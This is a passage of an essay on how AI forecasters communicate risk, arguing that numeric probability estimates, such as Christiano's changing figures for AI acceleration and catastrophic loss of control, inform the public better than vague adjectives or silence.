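Forecasters who keep quiet avoid all these risks, but the public then hears less than insiders know. IBTimes Australia reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding phrases for the press while admitting fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and nobody can check private conversations. If it's accurate, legislators and voters have been working from milder estimates than the people building the technology.

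When people with moderate forecasts stay silent, the public also gets a distorted view of the range of opinion. Old collections of AI predictions showed that people with striking forecasts are the most likely to announce them. Someone who puts the probability of transformative AI by 2031 at 15% may see no reason to write an article about it, so the public hears mainly from people who are nearly certain that it's coming or nearly certain that it isn't. That alone is enough reason for careful forecasters to publish their estimates, even unremarkable ones.

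Vague statements get attention and nobody can prove them wrong, but they also keep the forecaster from getting credit for being right, and they hide changes of mind. Christiano's numbers are therefore much more useful than his adjectives. In his second lecture, according to Infobae, he said that two months earlier he had given a 50% chance to a sustained acceleration of AI progress and now gave about two-thirds, based on data in which he had little confidence. Listeners could tell how far he had moved and how firmly he held the new view.

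People who hear a risk described only with an adjective can miss a large change in the estimate behind it. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Infobae gives his estimates from that month as 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he again called the risk over the next six to 12 months "meaningful", but his estimate for the coming year was by then around 10%, more than double the September figure.
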